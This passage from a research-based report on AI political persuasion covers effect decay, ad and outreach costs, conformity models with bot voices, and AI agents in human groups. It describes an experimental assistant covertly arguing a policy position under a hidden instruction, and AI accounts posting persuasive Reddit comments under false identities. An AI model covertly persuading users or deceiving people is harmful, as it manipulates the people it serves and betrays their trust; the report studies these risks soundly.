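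Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) found that two opposing messages canceled out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were an exception. For most voters, then, a chatbot's arguments in September would count for less than an opponent's in late October, and the opponent could use a chatbot too.

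Conversations between people, like those with AI, can change views for months, including views that evidence cannot settle. In a 2016 experiment by Broockman and Kalla, ten-minute doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had heard counterarguments.

### Can repeated messages add up?

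If each message's effect fades, a campaign can send more messages. How far the effects build up depends on the share that survives from one week to the next. If that share is *r* and each week's messages add a new effect of size *s*, the total is *s* after one week and *s* + *rs* after two. The total keeps growing until the amount lost each week equals the amount added, and it levels off at *s*/(1 − *r*).

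In the social media experiment, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 SD in three weeks, so 60% of it remained. If the same share remained each week, *r* would be about 0.84, since 0.84³ is about 0.60. At that rate, an effect halves in about four weeks, and the combined effect of repeated messages levels off at about 6.4 times one week's effect.

Suppose each week of a campaign's messages raises support for a policy by half a percentage point, and half of any gain fades within four weeks. Support is up by 1.6 points after four weeks and 2.8 after twelve, and it never rises by more than 3.2 points however long the campaign runs. To double that limit, the campaign must either double its weekly effect or find arguments that fade about half as fast.

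The same calculation on the month-long British follow-ups gives a ceiling of about five times the weekly effect, and the immigration study gives about nine. These multiples are very uncertain. Moving the three-week figure in the social media experiment down or up by one standard error would change the ceiling to 3.5 or almost 18 times the weekly effect. The full margin of error includes no fading at all, in which case there would be no ceiling. The experiment was also not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not committed in advance to how they would analyze it.

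The formula also assumes that effects fade steadily, and the shape of the decline may matter more than its speed. Suppose that 60% of every effect vanishes within a month but the other 40% is permanent. A single follow-up at one month would give the same result as the British one, yet the permanent parts of a year of weekly messages would add up to about twenty times the weekly effect. The social media results don't rule this out. The plateau from the fifth week to the eighth suggests that some of the effect had stopped fading, but the near-zero result at nine weeks suggests that it was still fading.

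A tenth message might not add as much as the first, because people may already have heard its best arguments or may start to distrust the sender. In the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys during eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The effect of passing remarks may also fade within days. It was 0.099 SD among users whose conversations had given the assistant an opening to raise its argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 SD overall. But users decided when to bring up relevant topics, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

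Researchers call very different results "durable". Costello and colleagues use the word for an effect that did not measurably fade in two months, and Hackenburg and colleagues use it for one that shrank by about 60% in one month. None of these trials followed people for much longer than nine weeks, so none shows that a change lasts from one election to the next. If effects fade because individuals change back, and 84% of converts keep their new view each week, the average convert holds it for about six weeks. For the number of converts to stay steady after the messages stop, each would have to win over one other person, on average, in that time.

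## Why does persuasion shrink outside experiments?

In nearly all the trials described so far, researchers paid people to read a message or to discuss politics with a chatbot. Outside experiments, people rarely have a reason to do either. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: a person must receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, so they measure only whether participants accept it.

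### Eight weeks with a stealthy assistant

Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to measure both steps together. In summer 2026, they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to try a new AI assistant. About one in 1,100 enrolled. The assistant could search the web, write code and make images, and people who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete weekly tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

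The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income. A second group of 1,106 used an unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also used an unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

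The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to argue for or against a basic income only when a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday questions about money lead naturally to it.

The assistant still had few openings to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggestions for financial questions on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

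Most political subjects would have come up even less often. Members of the stealth group averaged about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on this platform, and abortion in 0.04%. At those rates, at most one user in five would have raised immigration during the experiment, and about one in forty abortion.

The stealth effect of 0.034 SD, against 0.36 SD for the open conversation, came with a margin of error running from zero to 0.069.

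### Dividing up the tenfold gap

The stealth argument reached about half the group, and its estimated effect on those people was 0.068 SD. Limited exposure therefore explains a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five is the difference in effect between the people the stealth argument reached and those who had the open conversation.

One reason for that remaining gap is that the assistant made a weak case in the stealth conversations. When it raised basic income, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The assistant clearly argued its assigned side in only a little over half of the conversations that mentioned the policy. When assigned to oppose a basic income, it often began by granting the policy's benefits.

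But the total amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Users who saw any mention of the subject averaged nearly four conversations that included one, so over the eight weeks they read very roughly 200 words about it, about as many as in the open conversation, which took place in one sitting. Those words were scattered through conversations about something else, and their effect had weeks to fade.

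Part of the gap seems to come from the effect fading over time. A quarter of respondents had given the assistant a chance to make its argument in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on people the argument reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. Taken at face value, this splits the tenfold gap into a factor of two because the argument never reached some people, another factor of two because the effect faded, and a factor of about 2.6 because the message was weaker. The last two factors are rough because users chose when to talk about money.

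Velez and colleagues also looked for a dose response, meaning a larger effect on people who received more of the treatment. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the treatment moved them no further than the bottom third. This is only weak evidence against a dose response, because even if persuasion had risen in exact proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more, too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

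The stealth group rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it measurably less during the experiment, though the weekly payments gave them a reason to continue. The open conversation aroused far more suspicion, at 1.55 SD on the question about trying to persuade. But it was also about ten times as persuasive, so the two aroused roughly equal suspicion relative to how much they persuaded.

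### What the experiment may overstate or understate

Several features of the study's design probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would usually be. The subject was unfamiliar and cut across party lines, the researchers paid people to keep chatting, and they added features to the platform to create openings for persuasion. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election.

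Other features of the study may have reduced the effect. The researchers deliberately gave the model a restrained instruction. They did not train it to be more persuasive, as a company could, or steer users toward slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month before the treatment began, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company whose users have confided in its chatbot for years might have more influence over them. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but canceled it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the stealth effect lasted.

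Even the open conversation had a smaller effect here than in a conventional survey experiment. Before the launch, the researchers tested conversations about basic income on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The effect on Prolific was 0.56 SD with one of the assistant's two models and 0.82 SD with the other, compared with 0.36 SD among the recruited voters. The two tests differed in other ways, but people who take surveys for money may be easier to persuade than the voters a campaign wants to reach. The stealth treatment's effect was only 4% to 6% as large as the effects on Prolific.

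A company could also give its chatbot a general slant to the left or right, which would create many more chances to influence users than promoting a single policy would. In company figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in late September 2026 were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. But about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At those average rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every twenty weeks and some political or social question about once every twelve days. In practice, a minority of users probably accounts for most of these conversations.

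A general slant would also be easier to detect than one remark about basic income, because it would affect answers on thousands of topics. Anyone can look for it by asking a chatbot the same questions every month and comparing the answers.

### Text messages and advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns tried conversational AI on real voters in 2026, mostly by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI." These systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. A Republican strategist says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a human almost always writes the opening message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

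Most voters don't reply. Vector Political, one of the firms selling the service, told NPR that about 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts. That may be compatible with the 5% to 10% response rate if campaigns text the same person several times. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economist's essay, reports that 1.7% of targeted voters responded in one campaign, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

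Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters. At the lower response rate, 1,700 reply and between 170 and 340 have a long conversation. At the firm's rates, between 500 and 2,000 have a long conversation. If each long conversation produces a lasting five-point shift, which is generous for a contested election, the campaign gains between 9 and 100 supporters.

Campaigns could still find this worthwhile, since an AI conversation costs little once it has begun. But the response rate may fall as more campaigns try it. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* notes that many voters already ignore political texts and that companies such as Apple now filter them out of the main inbox.

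Far more money went into political advertisements made with AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 of these ads by September 4, backed by $80 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that the total had reached $137 million by late October and that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice of their AI content. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the final total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times what campaigns had spent in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the ads.

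The $187 million covers promoting the advertisements, not making them. AI can cut the cost of producing a video to almost nothing, but the campaign must still pay to show it to people. We can also learn little from this figure about persuasive dialogue, because a viewer can't argue with a thirty-second video.

### What does it cost to persuade one voter?

If a chatbot can argue for a few cents, the main expense becomes finding people for it to argue with. Chen and colleagues estimated this cost by recruiting people for political conversations in three ways, and compared the results with YouTube video ads. They assumed that each conversation had the same lasting effect as in their survey experiment, where support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about five percentage points.

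| Method | Cost per conversation or ad view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook-style ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Recruitment through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version published in 2026 gives a range of $48 to $75. These figures suggest that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade people, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on the third column.

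In the survey experiment, a video of a human advocate persuaded people about as much as the chatbot did. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain on YouTube, where people are waiting for something else to start. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect.

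With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. It is cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot method if it keeps more than about 2% of its experimental effect. It is reasonable to discount the advertisement's effect more than the chatbot's, because a person who answers a chatbot is at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through social media ads seemed less engaged in their conversations than people from Prolific, so the chatbot's effect should be discounted too. The estimates are best read as evidence that finding a willing listener costs roughly 48 to 74 times as much as showing someone an ad.

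Reaching large numbers of people is also hard. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1 for a conversation, only 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers calculate that if half of all American adults saw the offer and responded at the same rate, it would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. Prolific has only around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes spread over the whole country.

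### Do people object to talking with a political chatbot?

Low response rates could mean that people dislike political chatbots or that they dislike political messages in general. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about, then described a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to contact them. They randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

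People judged outreach by AI to be less acceptable than outreach by humans, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 0.55 in the UK. They also thought worse of the organization behind it and said they would be more inclined to avoid future campaigns. But describing the canvasser as AI rather than human made no detectable difference to their interest in taking part, which averaged slightly below the middle of the scale for both.

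Participants rated an imagined encounter, and people often say they would take part in things that they later ignore. Still, the result suggests that the main obstacle is the wish to be left alone, which human canvassers face too. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less socially awkward. A campaign might therefore use AI to reach some people who would never open the door to a volunteer.

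The damage to reputation may build up more slowly. If voters think worse of each organization that contacts them with a bot, and also avoid the next campaign, heavy use of AI outreach could reduce the attention voters give to all campaigns. California and North Dakota already require campaigns to say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, so campaigns there can't easily avoid the penalty by hiding the bot.

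### Is attention the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) expects this to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies doesn't translate into persuasion in the world, because participants have volunteered their attention and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly.

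Linch, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, is less certain. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch places today's systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, giving more weight to their apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as parts of persuasion, whereas Simon treats attention as an external limit on it. The disagreement affects what we should expect from better models. They can't give people more hours in the day, but they might be better company, and people would then spend more of their time with them.

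The shortage also differs between persuaders. A campaign lacks an audience for its arguments, so "attention" describes its shortage well. A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience but lacks openings to bring up politics without annoying people. Its problem is closer to the one in the stealth experiment, where people used the assistant constantly but seldom on the relevant subject.

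Tadepalli's main evidence from the midterms is that Republicans ran most of the AI advertisements and then did badly. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the ads had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This would be good evidence against an enormous effect but poor evidence about a small one. Polls include people whom ads have already persuaded, so an ad that won votes in September would raise a party's numbers in October's polls as well as its result in November. Only persuasion in the final days would make a party beat its polls. And if AI ads gave Republicans an extra half point at the end, an error of four and a half points in the other direction would hide it. To detect an effect of that size, a campaign would have to choose at random where to run its ads, as the Texas governor's campaign did in 2006.

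Foreign influence operations offer a different kind of evidence, because the people running them are willing to deceive people. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

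These cases show that AI text often fails to attract readers, so better writing evidently isn't enough by itself. But they don't show how often covert operations succeed. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and a competent group could run a freely available model on its own computers, where OpenAI would never see it. The first report also covers models from 2024.

In one covert experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o did better on a live forum than it had in an earlier test with paid raters. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments written by the model on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch recounts that the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing people's minds. When OpenAI had earlier asked paid raters to judge GPT-4o's arguments on similar subjects, the model ranked at around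 the 78th percentile.

The accounts also claimed false identities, including a rape victim and a counselor specializing in abuse. The study was plainly unethical, and the researchers abandoned it after a public backlash. Linch thinks the ethical violations make it more informative about malicious uses, since a propagandist wouldn't ask for consent either.

The Reddit result counts against the idea that AI persuades only people who know they are in a study. It is weaker evidence against the claim about attention, because people on that forum have asked for counterarguments and are waiting to read them. The AI accounts therefore had the willing audience that text campaigns and influence operations lacked. The result is also a percentile, which ranks persuaders against each other but doesn't measure how far anyone's views moved or for how long. We don't know how much of the accounts' success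 came from the invented life stories, which the stealth assistant never used.

### Small effects and close votes

An effect too small to change a country's general outlook can still decide a close vote. Suppose that five million people vote on a ballot measure, 30% of them use the same assistant, and its arguments for the measure switch 1% of those users' votes from no to yes. That is 15,000 votes. Each switch takes a vote from no and adds one to yes, so the margin changes by 30,000. For comparison, Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 12,000 votes out of five million.

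The 1% is the estimate for the stealth assistant in the basic income experiment, where the true effect could easily have been zero. A presidential vote would be harder to move. If the effect there were a quarter as large, the gap would change by 7,500 votes, which would not have been enough in Georgia. The company would also have to argue for one side to everyone, and millions of users could notice. A ballot measure on an unfamiliar subject is a more realistic target because fewer people have made up their minds and fewer journalists are watching.

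A short-lived effect can also decide a close vote. Most of the shifts described in the previous section had shrunk considerably within a month or two, but a voter only needs to hold a new opinion until election day. The resulting law or government can last for years after those opinions have faded.

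## What does majority-following predict when some of the voices are machines?

If people tend to adopt whatever view seems common around them, thousands of automated accounts repeating one opinion could spread it even with weak arguments. Whether the opinion would last after the accounts stopped posting depends on how people respond to a majority.

### Copying and conforming

Conformist bias makes the majority's share grow. People who copy at random also usually end up with the majority view, but that share stays the same on average, as in the town with the fair coin.

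In *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), simulated diners pick a restaurant by seeing where others are eating. When they copy without a conformist bias, the most popular restaurant changes over the evening.

The standard equation for conformist bias comes from Boyd and Richerson. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, set it out for learners who each meet three people at random. A share *p* of the population holds variant A, and the rest hold B. If all three people hold the same variant, the learner adopts it. If two hold A and one holds B, the learner adopts A with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, and the same rule applies to B when two of the three hold B. When *D* = 0, the learner copies one of the three at random, and when *D* = 1, the learner always adopts the majority's variant.

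The chance of meeting exactly two holders of A is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance of meeting exactly one is 3*p*(1 − *p*)². Conformity adds *D*/3 to A's chances in the first case and subtracts it in the second. The share holding A in the next round, *p*′, is therefore

*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

As long as both views exist, *p*(1 − *p*) is positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of 2*p* − 1. A therefore spreads when more than half the population holds it and declines when less than half does. With *D* = 0.2, a view held by 60% rises to about 61% in one round, and a view held by 40% falls to about 39%. Denton and colleagues prove that whichever view starts ahead eventually takes over completely.

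Even a slight bias toward the majority eventually leads everyone to adopt the more common variant. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a related formula in which an exponent *f* measures conformity and *f* = 1 means random copying. The same outcome occurs at *f* = 1.1, which is about as strong a bias as *D* = 0.2 when a variant's share of the population is near one half.

### Adding the machines

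The equation can be extended to include machines. The extension is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real campaign. Let *a* be the share of the voices people hear that belong to machines, all of which always assert A. The share of voices that people hear supporting A is then

*q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *a*

If people respond to the machines exactly as they respond to each other, the next round's support is

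*p*′ = *q* + *D* *q*(1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1)

With random copying (*D* = 0), any steady supply of machine voices eventually converts everyone, because the share holding B is multiplied by 1 − *a* each round. If 1% of voices are machines, that share takes 69 rounds to halve.

Conformity can stop this growth. At an equilibrium, support stays the same from one round to the next, so *p*′ = *p*. Since *p* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), setting the two expressions equal and multiplying by 1 − *a* gives

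−*a*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *a*) *D* *q*(1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1)

Full adoption, *q* = 1, always satisfies this. To find any other equilibrium, divide both sides by (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) and rearrange:

2*Dq*² − *Dq* + *a*/(1 − *a*) = 0

This quadratic has a solution only if *a*/(1 − *a*) is no greater than *D*/8. Above that level, full adoption is the only equilibrium, and the machines can take a belief from no support to everyone. This requires about 2.4% of the voices when *D* = 0.2 and about 11% when *D* = 1, because stronger conformists are harder to move away from an existing majority. The exponent formula gives similar thresholds, about 2.6% for *f* = 1.1 and 10.6% for *f* = 1.5, which is comparable to *D* = 1 near one half.

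Below the threshold, a new belief grows for a while and then stalls. With *D* = 0.2, it stalls at about 5% support when machines make up 1% of voices, and at about 13% when they make up 2%.

A belief that already has substantial support needs fewer machine voices to spread, because machines also lower the dividing line between losing support and gaining it. The line falls from 50% support to about 44% when machines are 1% of voices, and to about 34% when they are 2%. In a town where 40% already support the tax, support would still fall if machines were 1% of voices, but at 2% they would eventually win over the whole town.

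### After the machines stop

Suppose machines make up 3% of the voices in that town and stop after five or ten rounds. The table compares a town of random copiers with a town of mild conformists (*D* = 0.2), both starting at 40% support.

| How people learn | Length of campaign | Support when it stops | Support ten rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random copying | 5 rounds | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Conformity | 5 rounds | 45.7% | 39.0% |
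| Random copying | 10 rounds | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Conformity | 10 rounds | 53.4% | 58.8% |

Once the machines are gone, support among random copiers stays, on average, where the campaign left it. Among conformists, support falls after the short campaign but keeps rising after the longer one, because it has passed one half. Conformity therefore protects a population against a campaign unless the campaign is large enough to win a majority, in which case conformity sustains the result.

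Even the short campaign had some effect. Support among the conformists was 39% in the fifteenth round, and it would have fallen to 17% without the campaign. A campaign that fails to reach one half can still delay a belief's decline, perhaps past an election.

### Do people learn this way?

If we plot the chance of adopting a view against the share of people who hold it, random copying gives a straight line. Conformist bias gives an S-shaped curve, which is below the line when a minority holds the view and above it when a majority does. Several experiments have looked for that curve.

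Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, ran four experiments with 255 people, nearly all students at the University of St Andrews. In one, participants judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles. They then saw how up to 12 other people had answered and could change their minds. The S-shaped curve appeared only when participants saw many answers and had little confidence in their own. Even then, the majority had to be well over half before people followed it disproportionately. The researchers concluded that people respond to a majority in a conformist way, but often give more weight to their own first judgment.

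Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, found conformist bias in nearly everyone they tested. They paid 74 people, mostly Canadian undergraduates, to pick the longest of several lines, and showed them the real answers of others in their group. In one experiment 97% of participants showed some bias, and in another 91% did (85% by a less adjusted calculation). With two lines to choose from, participants had an even chance of choosing a line only once 75% of the others had picked it, while with six lines 35% was enough.

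The dividing line for a population is still one half, not 75%, if people on both sides need to see the same large majority against them before they switch. But this stubbornness does make it harder for machines to change the majority view. Under the curve that Muthukrishna and colleagues fitted for two options, machines would need to make up about 24% of all voices to carry a belief from almost no support to a majority, ten times the figure for *D* = 0.2. That calculation assumes that people follow majorities on political questions as they do when judging the lengths of lines.

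Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, found that people copied in proportion to what they saw. Visitors to Edinburgh Zoo could answer questions about animals and research by writing or drawing on a card. The researchers changed the mix of 16 sample cards on display and analyzed 738 replies. Cards that were mainly writing made up 35% of replies when every sample was a drawing and 93% when every sample was written. That share rose in a nearly straight line with the proportion of written samples, with no sign of disproportionate copying.

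The line was also only about half as steep as random copying would produce. Ten more percentage points of writing on display led to about five more in the replies, and the visitors' own preferences seem to have accounted for the rest. If people formed political views this way, the machines' influence would be limited and temporary. In a town that would settle at 40% support if left alone, machines making up 3% of voices would raise support to about 42%, and machines making up a quarter would raise it to about 53%. Once the machines stopped, about half of the remaining gain would disappear each round, even if support had passed 50%.

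Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that two earlier studies may have missed conformist bias because they offered no reward for accuracy and had no right answer. But people choosing a side on a tax or a candidate often have neither, so the studies that found no bias may be the better guide to politics. However, people may also go along with a majority to avoid disapproval, a motive that experiments with private answers largely exclude. Claidière and colleagues suggest that disproportionate copying might be more common when people are trying to avoid disapproval.

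*Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) reviewed the experiments and found no decisive evidence for an S-shaped curve over a straight line, or for the opposite curve, in which minorities have more influence than their numbers suggest. It also found that people usually give their own opinion too much weight. Data from communication games are similarly mixed. In *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (2014), 23% of the data sets showed clear evidence only that players favored some signs for their content, 16% showed clear evidence only of conformity, and 14% showed clear evidence of both. Players also tended to keep using their own signs unless they met a better one.

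Watching an opinion spread doesn't settle whether people are conforming to the majority either. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* argues that S-shaped curves can arise without conformity, for instance when people prefer one variant. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* defends the curves as evidence of conformity. According to Denton and colleagues, its simulations used different and possibly more realistic assumptions, and preference alone no longer produced the curve. Acerbi describes an analysis of how rumors spread on Twitter in which random copying fitted the data better than any of the biases tested. Random copying can also make a few posts hugely popular, since people are more likely to come across whatever is already common.

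The evidence supports a conformist response when people are unsure and see many others agree, but it does not support using one value of *D* for all beliefs. The danger of lock-in is therefore greatest for questions on which people have little information of their own.

### How the assumptions affect the result

The model assumes that everyone reconsiders their view in every round, but most people seldom reconsider a political opinion. If only a tenth of the town did so each month, the thresholds would stay the same but opinion would take about ten times as long to shift. The conformist town in the table, which passed one half in its eighth round, would need more than six years of continuous machine activity to reach that point, so a campaign of a few months would probably end too early.

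It also assumes that people give machines as much weight as neighbors. At half the weight, the threshold for *D* = 0.2 would rise from 2.4% of voices to 4.8%, and at a tenth of the weight it would be 20%. In a related experiment, Muthukrishna and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the answers that participants saw with random computer-generated ones. They told participants how likely a replacement was, but not which answers were fake. The share of decisions that participants changed after seeing the answers fell only from about 16% to 11%. Because the fake answers were random, the experiment shows how people respond to noise rather than to a coordinated campaign, which might make them more suspicious or mislead them more.

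There are good reasons to discount machine voices when following a majority. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2016) shows that following a majority helps a learner when its members would benefit from the same choice, and can harm the learner when they wouldn't. A bot pays no taxes, for example, so it has no stake in tax policy. A majority's agreement is also weaker evidence when all its members rely on one source, as accounts with a single operator do. Mercier and Morin found that people sometimes allow for this and sometimes ignore it.

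Machines on opposite sides can cancel much of each other's effect. At *D* = 0.2, if 2% of voices were machines asserting A and another 2% were machines asserting B, support for A in the town would fall from 40% to about 10%, whereas machines for A alone would have won over everyone. If each set of machines made up more than about 4.5% of the voices, their influence would outweigh conformity, and the town would settle at an even split.

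Evidence from the world is an even stronger check. Suppose one person in ten investigates the question in each round and concludes that B is right. With *D* = 0.2 and machines for A making up 3% of voices, support for A would settle at about 10% wherever it started. Without those investigations, the same machines would convert the whole town. This protection is stronger for claims about prices or the weather, which people can check more easily, than for claims about distant events or moral questions. Social pressure can weaken it. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who weigh the results they expect from a method against the benefit of agreeing with their colleagues. A scientist who cares enough about agreement may keep using the worse method.

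People may also follow the view they hear most often rather than the one most people hold, as Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019) point out in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*. If 26% of a population holds A but voices it three times as often as the others voice B, then A accounts for 51% of what people hear. Conformists would all end up adopting A if they counted statements, but would abandon it if they counted people. It isn't clear which people do. If they count statements, five accounts posting five times a day would have as much influence as 25 accounts posting once a day, and a campaign would need far fewer accounts than the thresholds suggest.

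The machines in the model never change their message, but *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) reports that AI agents can also copy one another. People in the model pass A on unchanged too, whereas real people often alter what they retell.

### Local majorities

People mostly hear from their own friends, colleagues and feeds, so a view can be rare in a country and still be the majority view among the people its supporters know. *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020) therefore applies the conformist rule to each person's contacts instead of to the whole population.

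Suppose 20% of a country holds A, and 40% of each person's contacts are chosen because they share that person's view, while the rest are met at random. A formula in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* implies that 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52%, of A's supporters' contacts also hold A, so it looks to them like the majority view. But only 12% of its opponents' contacts hold A, and there are four times as many opponents, so support still falls. With *D* = 0.2, it drops from 20% to 18.8% in one round, compared with 18.1% if everyone mixed at random.

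Tight clusters let a campaign succeed with fewer machines. Suppose the town has ten neighborhoods of equal size whose residents hear only from each other. With *D* = 0.2, a campaign needs 2.5 machine voices for every 100 human ones in the neighborhoods it targets. It could convert everyone in one neighborhood with a tenth of the machines it would need for the whole town, then move those machines to the next neighborhood.

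In practice, residents of a converted neighborhood would also hear from people outside it. If those outsiders all held B, they would have the same effect as machines that always asserted B, so the earlier equation applies with A and B reversed. After the campaign left, A would survive only if outsiders made up less than about 2.4% of the voices residents heard with *D* = 0.2, or 11% with *D* = 1. With the curve from the line-judging experiment, the limit would be about 24%. Few workplaces or neighborhoods are isolated enough to stay below the lowest limit, but a closed online group could be.

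Isolated groups may also need more than conformity to stay different. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* predicts that reinforcing norms sustains lasting differences between groups, such as those between the Amish and their neighbors. If so, a local majority created by machines would be fragile unless its members began to hold one another to the new view.

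## Can AI agents create the appearance of a majority?

The conformity model assumed that people respond to AI agents as they respond to one another. Several experiments have tested this by putting people in groups with AI agents, which are language models that take part in a game or discussion as group members. In nearly all of them, participants knew they were or might be dealing with AI, so the results show how much agreement among AI agents sways people when nobody hides that the agents are AI.

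### Groups that mix people and agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested groups of 24 players with different mixes of people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the players at random and showed both partners the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each player described it in one sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The human players earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

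| Agents among the 24 players | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further toward the other's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | |
| 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but not clearly |
| 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.73 | People |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different things. Players settled on pictures from life in the groups with 3 agents, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and on lists of shapes in the groups with 18, such as "triangle" and "square".

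The agents were copies of one model, so their descriptions resembled each other from the first round, and the agents changed their descriptions less than people did. A person who met several agents therefore kept reading much the same sentence. With eight agents in the group, the agents scored 60.7% for contributing to the final vocabulary. That score adjusts for the number of agents, so it means that when the words in the final vocabulary first appeared, each agent used them roughly one and a half times as often as each person did.

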